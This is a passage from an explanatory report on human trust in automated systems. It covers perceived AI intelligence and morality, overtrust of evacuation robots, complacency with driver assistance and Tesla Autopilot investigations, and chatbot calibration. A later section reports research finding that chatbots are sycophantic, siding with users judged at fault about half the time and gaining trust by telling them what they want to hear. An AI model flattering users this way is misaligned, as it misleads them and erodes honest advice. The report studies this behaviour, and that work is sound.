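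The difference in trust is even larger, but part of it reflects OmegaAI's lower starting point. In Study 2b, participants trusted the unintelligent OmegaAI about 1.8 points less than the unintelligent Tom on a seven-point scale, and the breakthrough roughly closed that gap. Unlike a man of low intelligence, who can still be honest and kind, an AI of low intelligence may simply seem broken. Some of the new trust in OmegaAI may therefore be a reasonable belief that it now works.

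Myers and Everett found that people's inferences between morality and intelligence depended on which trait came first and who had it. A simple halo effect can't fully explain this, because it would spread from any good trait to any other in much the same way. In one study, learning that an agent had become more moral raised its perceived intelligence more than learning that it had become more intelligent raised its perceived morality. Participants also expected intelligence to improve moral knowledge more than moral motivation. They seem to have had a theory about how intelligence and morality are connected, though a halo effect may also have contributed.

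Participants may have assumed that responsible developers would make any advanced system behave well. Myers and Everett think this unlikely, because the story attributed the change only to a breakthrough in intelligence, and because people drew a similar conclusion about Tom. But participants could still have made this assumption without the story suggesting it. If they did, their expectation resembles reality, where more capable models have usually also had extensive safety training.

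Myers and Everett warn that even in that case, people who believe intelligence itself makes AI moral may see less need for the safety work that produces its good behaviour, and may stop demanding it.

### More trust and more fear

The danger ratings are a problem for the claim that people treat competence as a sign of safety. If they did, a large rise in OmegaAI's intelligence should have made it seem much less dangerous. In Study 2b, perceived danger fell so little that the data fitted "no change" about equally well. In Study 3, people expected the more intelligent AI to be more dangerous. Greater intelligence raised the perceived danger of AI in four of the nine studies, lowered it in two and made no clear difference in the other three.

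Many participants in Study 3 must have expected OmegaAI to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous. If their answers followed a bell curve, about 78% expected it to become more trustworthy and about 68% expected it to become more dangerous, so at least 46% expected both.

A person can consistently trust an AI's intentions more and consider it more dangerous. Suppose someone thinks a smarter AI is half as likely to turn against people but could do three times as much damage if it did. That person has good reason to hold both views, since the expected harm has risen by half. People make similar judgments about surgeons, whom they trust more than barbers and allow to do things that could kill them.

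Myers and Everett suggest that intelligence makes an AI seem better motivated, which reduces the sense of danger, and more powerful, which increases it. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether the description brings to mind the AI's motives or its power. Pilot Study B, one of the two studies in which perceived danger fell, illustrated the AI's intelligence with a breakthrough in vaccine research. Myers and Everett later dropped that description because it mixed intelligence with benefit. The affect heuristic would predict the fall in perceived danger, since readers learned of a large benefit to humanity as well as the AI's intelligence. A single pilot can't settle the matter, but it suggests that people find AI less threatening when they think about how it benefits them than when they think about how capable it is.

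Usefulness and perceived competence may affect perceived risk differently. A person who uses an AI assistant experiences its ability almost entirely as help. Someone who reads in a newspaper that an AI has broken into a computer network learns about an ability that hasn't helped them, and may well become more afraid.

Researchers often measure trust with the Trust in Automation Scale, a questionnaire on which agreeing that a system may have harmful effects lowers the trust score. A person who both trusts and fears a system would therefore get a middling score, as would someone with no strong opinion.

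A large survey in China supports the idea that perceived competence and perceived risk are only loosely connected. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026) uses face-to-face interviews with 10,294 adults, conducted between October 2024 and February 2025. Its main analysis covers the 6,617 people who gave substantive answers to the key questions. It tests how well four kinds of trust in automated technology predict the benefits and risks people see in AI: a general readiness to trust the technology, and beliefs about its competence, benevolence and integrity, the qualities in Mayer and colleagues' model. Each kind is tested while controlling for the other three and for the person's knowledge of AI.

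All four were associated with higher perceived benefits, but only belief in benevolence was associated with lower perceived risk (a standardised coefficient of −0.20, where 0 means no relation). The coefficient for competence was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero, and in a further check, people who thought automated systems more competent saw somewhat more risk in certain applications. People who were generally ready to trust technology saw both more risk and more benefit. The paper calls this combination "vigilant trust", meaning openness to a technology with continued attention to what could go wrong.

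The evidence for that interpretation is indirect, because the survey did not measure vigilance. People interested in AI may have heard more about both its benefits and its risks. The survey also used one question each to measure belief in competence, benevolence and integrity, and it can't show what causes what. The main analysis left out more than a third of those interviewed because they answered "do not know", and they may have had the least experience of AI.

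Still, the benevolence result agrees with Study 3, which used different methods in a different country. In Study 3, people who expected a larger gain in moral motivation also expected a smaller increase in danger, while their expectations about moral competence made no difference to how much more danger they expected. Both studies suggest that competence makes AI seem safer mainly when people take it as a sign of good intentions. The man's assistant is polite, patient and apparently on his side, which may reassure him more than its knowledge of pharmacology does.

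Perceived risk did not put people off in China either. Those who thought AI was riskier were slightly more willing to accept it, and perceived benefit was the strongest predictor of acceptance. So a developer can't assume that customers who call AI dangerous in surveys will use its products cautiously.

### Following a robot that had just failed

All these studies relied on people's stated opinions. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) observed how people behaved when a robot that had made a bad impression gave them directions in an apparent emergency.

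Participants came for what they thought was a study involving a robot and a survey. A robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, led each of them to a conference room. For half of the participants, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. While each participant was behind the closed door of the conference room, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a fire alarm. Participants opened the door to see the robot, now brightly lit, pointing to an exit at the back of the building. They could also leave the way they had come in, through a doorway marked with exit signs.

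In Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), all 26 participants followed the robot, including the half who had just watched it get lost. The researchers then tried worse failures with smaller groups, bringing the total to 42 volunteers. An experimenter told some people that the robot had broken down, and they followed it anyway. People began to question its directions only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself, and some still obeyed when it pointed them towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

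A good impression can't explain this behaviour, because half of the 26 people had reason to form a bad one. The result fits better with the asymmetry in Efendic and colleagues' replication, where learning that a technology had few benefits did not make it seem riskier. Perhaps a robot that is poor at finding conference rooms seems disappointing rather than dangerous. But the researchers had expected people to ignore a guide that had failed. The robot had the word "emergency" on its side and was the only source of instructions in the smoke, and the researchers suggested that it had become an authority figure under time pressure.

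The researchers, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, call this behaviour overtrust and take it as preliminary evidence that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning. But the participants may have had reasons to follow the robot that would not apply in a real fire. A student who suspected that the smoke was fake would lose nothing by following the robot, and might do so out of politeness or to finish the experiment. So the experiment is strong evidence that people rely on a robot after seeing it fail, but weaker evidence that they trust it.

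The same group had run an online version in which people behaved quite differently. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), participants had to find their way out of two virtual mazes and could choose each time whether to use a robot guide. In the first maze, the robot led some of them straight to the exit, but for others it took a long detour or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. In the emergency version, participants had 60 seconds to get out and "survive". Of those who had used a good robot in the first maze, 29 of 30 chose it again, compared with only 31 of the 60 who had used a bad one.

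In another version, the stake was a bonus of up to a dollar for a quick exit rather than survival. Of the 60 people who had followed a bad robot, 42 used it again, and 20 of those 42 did not say that they trusted it. Many were curious, and others thought poor help was better than none. Anyone who recorded only the choices would have mistaken this reliance for trust.

After one failure, about half of users stopped relying on the robot in the virtual emergency, but nobody did in the smoke-filled hallway. The two experiments differed in more than realism. In the maze, people had just lost the game because of the robot and had time to decide before the next round. In the building, the robot's earlier mistake had delayed them by only a minute or so, and the alarm was already sounding. Still, the online result would have been a very poor guide to how people acted in the building.

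Later work by the group suggests that whether people follow the robot also depends on who else is there. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes a simulation in which people could follow either a robot or groups of people running towards a different exit. Most followed the crowd, an option the 2016 participants did not have. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) explains that few such questions have been answered because physical evacuation experiments are difficult and expensive, and a convincing emergency is hard to stage.

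### What imaginary systems cannot show

The OmegaAI study has the same weakness as the virtual maze study, because participants had nothing at stake. They read about the AI and rated its trustworthiness on a scale, but none had to take a tablet on its advice. Myers and Everett acknowledge this limit and suggest experiments in which people watch an AI perform a task or receive its advice. The robot studies show that having something at stake could change the results a lot, in either direction.

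The descriptions also told participants that experts had correctly measured OmegaAI's intelligence, a kind of knowledge users never have. The man has to judge his assistant's ability from answers he often can't check, and his impression builds up over months along with habit and affection. A study lasting a few minutes can't show whether continued use strengthens the inference from intelligence to good intentions, or whether a few bad answers would end it.

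Another drawback of questionnaires is that asking people how dangerous an AI would be makes them consider the possibility, and may remind them of films or news reports about AI escaping control. The man who asked about ibuprofen was thinking about his back. If the possibility of harm never occurred to him, a survey question would have introduced it. The fear people report in these studies, even when sincere, may therefore have little influence on everyday use.

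A story about an imaginary system also can't show that people trust it too much overall, because the only evidence about OmegaAI is what the researchers wrote. Myers and Everett can fairly say that the text gave participants no reason to think OmegaAI cares about people, because it was about the AI's ability to reach its goals. To find out whether people's overall trust is too high, researchers need a real system with a known failure rate and participants who have something to lose when it fails.

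## Driver assistance: how uneventful use breeds complacency

Researchers can study driver assistance in real use, where users have a lot to lose. In what engineers call Level 2 automation, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the human must supervise at all times. Nobody knows exactly how often systems such as Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise fail, but researchers have filmed people using driver assistance for weeks, and insurers and the American government have examined crash records.

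### How checking declines

Automation complacency means checking a system less after it has worked well. A driver watches the road for an hour while her car keeps to its lane, and she has nothing to correct. Watching is tiring and her phone is more interesting, so she watches less. She still arrives safely, which seems to confirm that she didn't need to watch. When the car meets something it can't handle, she is looking elsewhere, or looking at the road without expecting to have to act.

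The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then ask the same people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching for rare events, and an operator who suddenly has to take over has had little recent practice.

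In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the later experiments and found that complacency appeared mainly when other tasks competed for people's attention. It affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not eliminate it. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and two colleagues, people missed more of an automated monitor's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied.

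Checking less is sometimes reasonable. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that nobody can call an operator complacent without first working out how often an ideal operator would check. If failures are rare and do little harm, an occasional glance may be enough. But at motorway speed a failure can kill within seconds, so an ideal supervisor of a Level 2 car would hardly ever look away.

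Better automation can therefore make driving more dangerous. A hypothetical car needs its driver to intervene once every 1,000 miles, and the driver, who is wary, fails to do so one time in a hundred. The car crashes once every 100,000 miles. After an update, it needs intervention only once every 10,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and fails to intervene one time in five. The car now crashes once every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before. Whether the update makes driving safer depends on how much the driver's attention falls. In this example, it would have reduced crashes if the driver had missed fewer than one intervention in ten.

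### Looking at the road without expecting to act

An obvious remedy is to make drivers keep their eyes on the road. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes how six researchers at Volvo Cars tested this remedy in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Each driver supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle in front moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag that the driver had to intervene to avoid.

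Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still hit the car or bag while looking straight at it. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibility did not prevent these crashes. Victor and colleagues conclude that drivers have to understand that they need to act, and that looking at a threat with their hands on the wheel is not enough.

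People on a carmaker's test track may have assumed that nobody would let them hit anything dangerous, and a garbage bag poses little danger, so the share could be lower on a public road. But these drivers had only half an hour of reliable assistance to make them complacent, while an owner may have had years.

Automation also delays drivers who do react. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later with the automation on, and had less time left before a possible collision. Most of them had anticipated the hazards when driving manually.

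Many regular users of driver assistance say they are comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, surveyed about 200 owners of each of three systems. Its *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports that 53% of Super Cruise users said this, as did 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users. None of the three systems can drive safely without supervision.

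Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, which may help explain why its users were the most comfortable. IIHS thinks marketing probably contributed too. The owners also differed from the start, since most Super Cruise and Autopilot owners were men, while ProPILOT's were about evenly split between men and women. In the published version of the survey, *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024), all three groups said they were more likely to do other things while using their systems than while driving unassisted.

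### How attention changes over weeks

Surveys can't show whether drivers become less attentive with experience, so IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology filmed them. In IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), ten people drove a Volvo S90 with its Pilot Assist system for a month. By the end they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the beginning, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. (IIHS published these figures as a correction after finding errors in how it had coded the video.)

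A later month-long trial followed 29 Volvo drivers in three groups, each with a different version of the Pilot Assist software. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that all three groups ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with Pilot Assist than without it. Two of the groups were more distracted in the second half of the month than in the first, which fits the complacency theory.

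The third group fits it less well. These nine drivers, whom IIHS recruited because they drove a lot on highways, were distracted more than 30% of the time throughout the month. They may have relaxed within days or trusted the car from the start. Drivers also decide when to switch the system on, and some may do so because they want to answer a message. Part of the extra distraction may therefore be a reason for using the automation rather than a result of it.

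The same IIHS report describes 14 first-time users of partial automation who drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot monitored attention only by measuring the turning force of the driver's hands on the wheel. If it detected none for a short time, it displayed a message and a flashing light. If the driver didn't respond, the alerts became louder and more insistent, and eventually the car slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

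The drivers covered a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, roughly one every three miles. About half the warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough. Only 72 escalated beyond the first reminder. Between the first week and the fourth, first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26% while escalations fell by 64%.

Escalations fell even though the drivers had become less attentive. Video showed that, around the time of the reminders, they increasingly looked away from the road, did other things and took both hands off the wheel. They had learned how long they could ignore the reminders and how to clear them with a nudge. A Tesla driver interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* seemed to treat the nudging as the task, and described forgetting "to do the nudging" during a phone call.

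In a 2022 IIHS survey, the vast majority of drivers who had received such reminders called them helpful and said they felt safer using the system. That makes reminders easier to introduce, but drivers who feel safer because the car monitors them might also relax more.

### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

Inattention would matter less if the automation prevented more crashes than it caused. IIHS and the affiliated Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) have looked for this benefit and found little evidence of it. IIHS president David Harkey calls partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats" (IIHS, 2024).

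The Highway Loss Data Institute used insurance claims to separate the effect of partial automation from that of the simpler safety features that usually come with it. Nissan Rogues from 2017–19 with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles. Adding ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation system, brought no further reduction. BMWs and Minis from 2013–17 with the warning and braking features had 13% fewer such claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, had 25% fewer. Adding BMW's partial automation brought no statistically significant further reduction.

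Claims data are a blunt instrument for this purpose. They don't show whether the driver had switched the automation on, and they include many minor collisions at low speed, where people seldom use it. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore examined police reports from 17 states, counting only the kinds of crash that the technology might prevent. At first ProPILOT Assist looked effective:

| Equipment on the Nissan Rogue | Front-to-rear crashes compared with cars without it |
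|---|---|
| Collision warning and automatic braking | −49% |
| The same, plus adaptive cruise control | −54% |
| ProPILOT Assist | −62% |

But cars with ProPILOT Assist did just as well on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use it, as on fast ones, so something else about the cars or their owners was probably responsible. Better headlights may be one reason. Cicchino found that Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have them, and that the differences in crash rates were greatest in the dark. For the BMWs, partial automation had no significant effect on how often cars left their lane.

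These studies do not show that partial automation is harmless. It could prevent some crashes by keeping the car in its lane and cause a similar number by making the driver less attentive, leaving the total about the same. The cars studied are also old, and newer systems may do better. IIHS again says in *On vehicle automation federal regulators have some catching up to do* that it has yet to find "consistent evidence" that existing automated systems make driving safer.

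*New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, from GHSA, the association of American state highway safety offices, welcomes Waymo's low crash rate, but that rate is not evidence about the safety of a car that needs its driver to pay attention. The robotaxis also differ from a Nissan in their sensors and where they drive, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of removing the human supervisor.

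### The Autopilot investigation

In August 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, began investigating eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles. It later widened the inquiry to 956 reported crashes. According to *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), NHTSA set aside about half of these because the data were insufficient, the other driver was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated.

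Of the remaining 467 crashes, 145 involved a car losing its grip on a slippery road, and 111 involved a driver who had apparently switched off the automatic steering unintentionally. In the other 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. Thirteen of these frontal crashes killed a total of 14 people.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes how the frontal crashes happened. For 109 of them, investigators could determine how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. In 59 of those, the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds, in which a car at 65 mph covers about 145 metres. Investigators could also reconstruct the driver's response in 135 incidents, and in 82% of those the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. The drivers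 crashed despite meeting Tesla's own criteria for attention.

These figures describe how Autopilot crashes happen but are little help in estimating how often. NHTSA could not calculate a reliable crash rate, because Tesla mostly receives data on crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags inflate in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. Inattentive drivers also crash ordinary cars, so late braking alone doesn't prove that Autopilot made the drivers inattentive.

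NHTSA compared Tesla with other manufacturers and called it an "industry outlier" for combining permissive automation with weak checks on the driver. Autopilot also resisted a driver who tried to steer, then switched its steering off, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested let the driver adjust course and then resumed. This gives a driver who wants to keep the assistance a reason not to touch the wheel. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* supports the same concern, though it notes that Super Cruise also stops centring the car when the driver steers.

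Other carmakers' safeguards were weak too, not just Tesla's. IIHS rated how well 14 systems monitor drivers and respond to misuse. Only one, from Lexus, earned an "acceptable" rating, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Says First Partial Driving Automation Ratings Show Vehicle Manufacturers Have Work* (2024). Two were rated "marginal" and the other 11 did worse.

### What the 2023 recall changed

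In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all its cars on American roads. It accepted in its filing that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update meant to make warnings more effective and to reduce confusion about whether the automatic steering was on.

NHTSA closed its investigation the following April and immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes after the update and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) adds that when NHTSA covered the camera inside the car, it found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.

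The covered-camera test shows that the update did little when the car couldn't see the driver, but leaves open whether it helped when the camera had a clear view. The twenty crashes are also hard to interpret without knowing how far people drove on Autopilot in those months. By January 2026, NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) counted 2,007,492 cars with the update, or 98.8%, but NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion about whether their drivers now pay more attention.

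### The crash in Katy

Driver assistance may be on during a crash without having caused it. On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed through the brick wall of a house, killing Martha Avila, who was 76. The driver told the sheriff's office that an automated driving system was engaged. ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) accordingly described the car as "using an automated driving feature".

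Tesla soon gave a different account. Its head of self-driving, Ashok Elluswamy, said the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026). *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, also says this. It found that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more advanced Level 2 system, and then overrode it with the accelerator at 100%. The car was going faster than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone and went straight where the road ended and drivers had to turn right.

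The driver's statement was therefore partly true but misleading about the cause. A complacent driver does too little, whereas this one floored the accelerator, so the crash doesn't fit the usual sense of complacency. Investigators have not established why he did it. He may have meant to brake, and a confused handover between car and driver could still have played a part. Notebookcheck reports that he faces a manslaughter charge, and NTSB has yet to determine the probable cause. Claims Journal's *Recall of 2.2 Million Tesla Vehicles Over Acceleration Claims Rejected* (2026) reports that in December NHTSA rejected a petition to recall Teslas over claims that they could accelerate suddenly. That decision concerned the wider fleet and doesn't settle what happened in Katy.

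The Katy crash is a reason to read crash counts with caution. *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room* (Condon, 2026) lists it among 46 special NHTSA investigations of Tesla's driver-assistance technology over a decade. NHTSA needs only a suspicion that the system was in use to open such an investigation. Manufacturers must also report serious crashes if driver assistance was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so the reports can include crashes in which the driver had already taken over. In a letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) calls this the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with such technology.

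The public often can't tell these cases apart. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a New Jersey crash in which a car crossed a highway median and killed a man. Tesla's own data showed that driver assistance was engaged when the car crossed. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports further deaths found in federal records, but redactions limit what outsiders can learn about them.

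Electrek counted three concurrent NHTSA investigations into Full Self-Driving in March 2026. One concerns 58 incidents of traffic violations, such as running red lights, and another concerns how Tesla reports crashes. The third covers about 3.2 million cars and concerns fog, glare and other conditions that obscure the cameras' view. NHTSA had linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal, when it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA (2026) says it will assess whether the system can detect that its view has deteriorated and alert the driver with enough time to respond. This inquiry bears most directly on complacency, because a driver who has stopped watching the road may have no other warning.

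## Chatbots: fluency, confidence and agreement

A chatbot's wrong answer usually has the same grammar, tone and layout as a right one, so even a careful reader may not notice the error, whereas a driver who looks up in time can see that her car is leaving its lane. People also tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know, as the man with the sore back did when he asked about ibuprofen.

Some tasks give clear feedback. A computer science student interviewed for *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (Bouyzourn and Birch, 2025) said he trusted the chatbot to debug code because "either it gets it right or I still have the bug". Someone who hasn't read the original gets no such signal from a summary. Yet the students in the accompanying survey trusted ChatGPT about as much for summarising as for coding.

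In *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, Gulati and Oliver (2026) argue that people trust chatbots for different reasons than they trust industrial machines. Factory operators learn a machine's limits through training and by watching it work. Chatbot users, they say, rely on fluent language, a human-like manner, quick and consistent replies, and ease of use. Gulati and Oliver conclude that trust in chatbots is often higher, forms faster and is less well calibrated. Their paper presents no new data, and trained operators can overtrust machines too, as the crew of the Royal Majesty did. But other researchers have run experiments on some of the cues Gulati and Oliver list.

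### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can judge a chatbot's answers from its wording. They showed 301 people in the United States questions with a language model's answers, usually with explanations, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. Some questions were multiple-choice, ranging from high-school to professional difficulty, and others were trivia. Most participants had no expertise in the subjects, and the researchers told those given trivia questions not to look anything up.

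The researchers also measured how confident each model was. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model assigned to the option it chose. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". Chatbot users don't normally see these numbers.

The table compares people with models by how often confidence was higher for a randomly picked right answer than for a randomly picked wrong one. Guessing would score 50%.

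| Model and type of question | Model's internal confidence | People reading its ordinary explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 78% | 59% |

The models' internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, and little of it reached the reader.

Confidence with a score of 60% doesn't help a user much in deciding which answers to check. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong, and he checks the half he trusts least. If his confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, he will check about 63% of the wrong ones, instead of the 50% he would check by choosing at random. With a score of 75%, he would check about 81% of them.

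People also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. UC Irvine (2025), announcing the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, says that people "generally overestimate" the accuracy of such models. The study's design doesn't fully support such a broad claim. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. A participant used to a chatbot that answers 90% of everyday questions correctly would have overestimated its accuracy here, even if their usual trust in it was about right. This objection applies less to the results in the table, because a person can rank answers well even if they are too confident in all of them.

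In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Some responses had a long explanation, some had a short one, and some gave only the answer and a phrase about how sure the model was. For GPT-3.5, the median length was 115 words for long explanations and 34 for short ones. People were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in those with none. But long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

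A long, orderly explanation from a person is some evidence of knowledge, because bluffing at length is hard. But a language model can produce a hundred fluent words in support of a wrong answer as easily as a right one. Explanations that included "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence, so such phrases are a possible remedy.

All three models are old, and current ones would answer more of these questions correctly. Better accuracy would reduce the overestimate, but it wouldn't by itself help people spot the remaining errors.

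Asking the chatbot how sure it is may not help much either. Bittel, in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, describes research in which people and four language models predicted how well they would do at tasks such as answering trivia and guessing the winners of football games. Both tended to be overconfident, and the models did not appear to detect their mistakes. This is compatible with the results in the table, because a model's stated confidence can differ from its internal probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier work that found stated confidence less accurate than those probabilities.

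### Answers that agree with the user

Many chatbots are sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with or flatter their users at the expense of accuracy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. The researchers chose only posts in which the forum had decided against the writer. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

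A user can learn little from such agreement. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance he was right in a quarrel. Even if a model sided with everyone who was right, as well as 51% of those who were wrong, its support should raise his confidence only to 66%.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four forum posts and read a reply that either supported or criticised the poster's actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

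People who received support felt 25% to 62% more in the right than those who received criticism, and were 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were smallest in the live conversations. Many participants also wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. Among those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

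Participants also rated the supportive answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the two experiments for which the paper gives percentages, they trusted the chatbot's ability 6% to 8% more and its integrity 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more willing to use it again. These increases in trust are modest, but they followed a single exchange. In the imagined quarrels, the reply that earned more trust was also the one that contradicted the forum's verdict. A chatbot can therefore gain people's trust in its ability by telling them what they want to hear.

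It is less clear whether agreement raises trust or criticism lowers it. The experiments had no neutral condition, because people often read supposedly neutral replies as support. According to an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the score for trust in integrity included being considerate and having goodwill. Someone who has just heard that his behaviour was unacceptable might well rate the chatbot low on both. Willingness to use the chatbot again is also only a stated intention, and people who later regretted taking its advice might not go back.

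One of the experiments with imagined quarrels also varied whether participants believed the reply came from an AI or a person. They trusted the same words less, and rated them lower in quality, when they believed an AI had written them. But the reply changed their view of the quarrel just as much.

Agreement seems to matter more than a friendly manner. Cheng and colleagues rewrote some replies in the tone of a close friend, which had little effect on trust and none on people's judgments of the quarrel. In Bouyzourn and Birch's survey, students who found ChatGPT more human-like did not trust it significantly more, and one student said in an interview that any attempt to seem human made her distrust it. *CompanionSim* (2026) reports that people liked simulated chatbots slightly less, and trusted their competence slightly less, when the chatbots behaved like companions. Trust also fell when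 the chatbots claimed to have a relationship with the user or invalidated the user. These results count against Gulati and Oliver's view that a human-like manner is central to trust, but the effect of long explanations fits their claim about fluent language.

### Why frequent users trust chatbots more

If fluent and agreeable answers build trust, people who use chatbots often should trust them more than people who seldom do, and surveys have found that they do. For *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 123 people in the United States in December 2024. They used a statistical procedure to sort the respondents into three groups by their views of chatbots' trustworthiness, fairness and risk. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

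| Group | People | Likelihood of false or unhelpful answers | Reliability | Use chatbots more than once a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant Skeptics | 37 | 3.80 | 2.24 | 41% |
| Cautious Trusters | 42 | 2.76 | 3.23 | 62% |
| Confident Adopters | 44 | 2.16 | 3.19 | 75% |

Frequent users were more likely to be Confident Adopters and less likely to be Hesitant Skeptics. The affect heuristic would predict this, since people who like a product should see less risk in it. But Cautious Trusters saw more risk than Confident Adopters even though both groups thought chatbots equally reliable, so seeing more risk doesn't always mean trusting less. The risk questions also covered only what a user might see in an answer, such as insults, stereotypes or false information. They omitted malicious use and other harms that may never appear in a user's own conversations.

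Bouyzourn and Birch surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two-thirds of them in computer science. Those who used ChatGPT more than once a week rated their trust in it at 3.43 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.85 for the others. Students who said they understood how language models work trusted it somewhat less than those who said they did not or were unsure.

The researchers also tested how well seven beliefs about ChatGPT predicted overall trust. Perceived expertise was the strongest predictor, followed by the belief that ChatGPT posed little ethical risk. The other five, which included ease of use, transparency and reputation, did not significantly predict trust when all seven were analysed together. Students who saw ChatGPT as competent therefore tended to trust it more. But "it is an expert" and "I trust it" are similar statements, and a student who rates one generously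 may do the same with the other.

Neither survey shows that using a chatbot increases trust, because each questioned people only once. Suppose 100 people try a chatbot, and 50 rate their trust at 4 out of 5 and the other 50 at 2. If all of the first group and 25 of the second go on to use it every week, the weekly users will have an average trust of 3.33 and those who stopped will have an average of 2, even though nobody's trust has changed. Bouyzourn and Birch suggest that trust and use may each increase the other.

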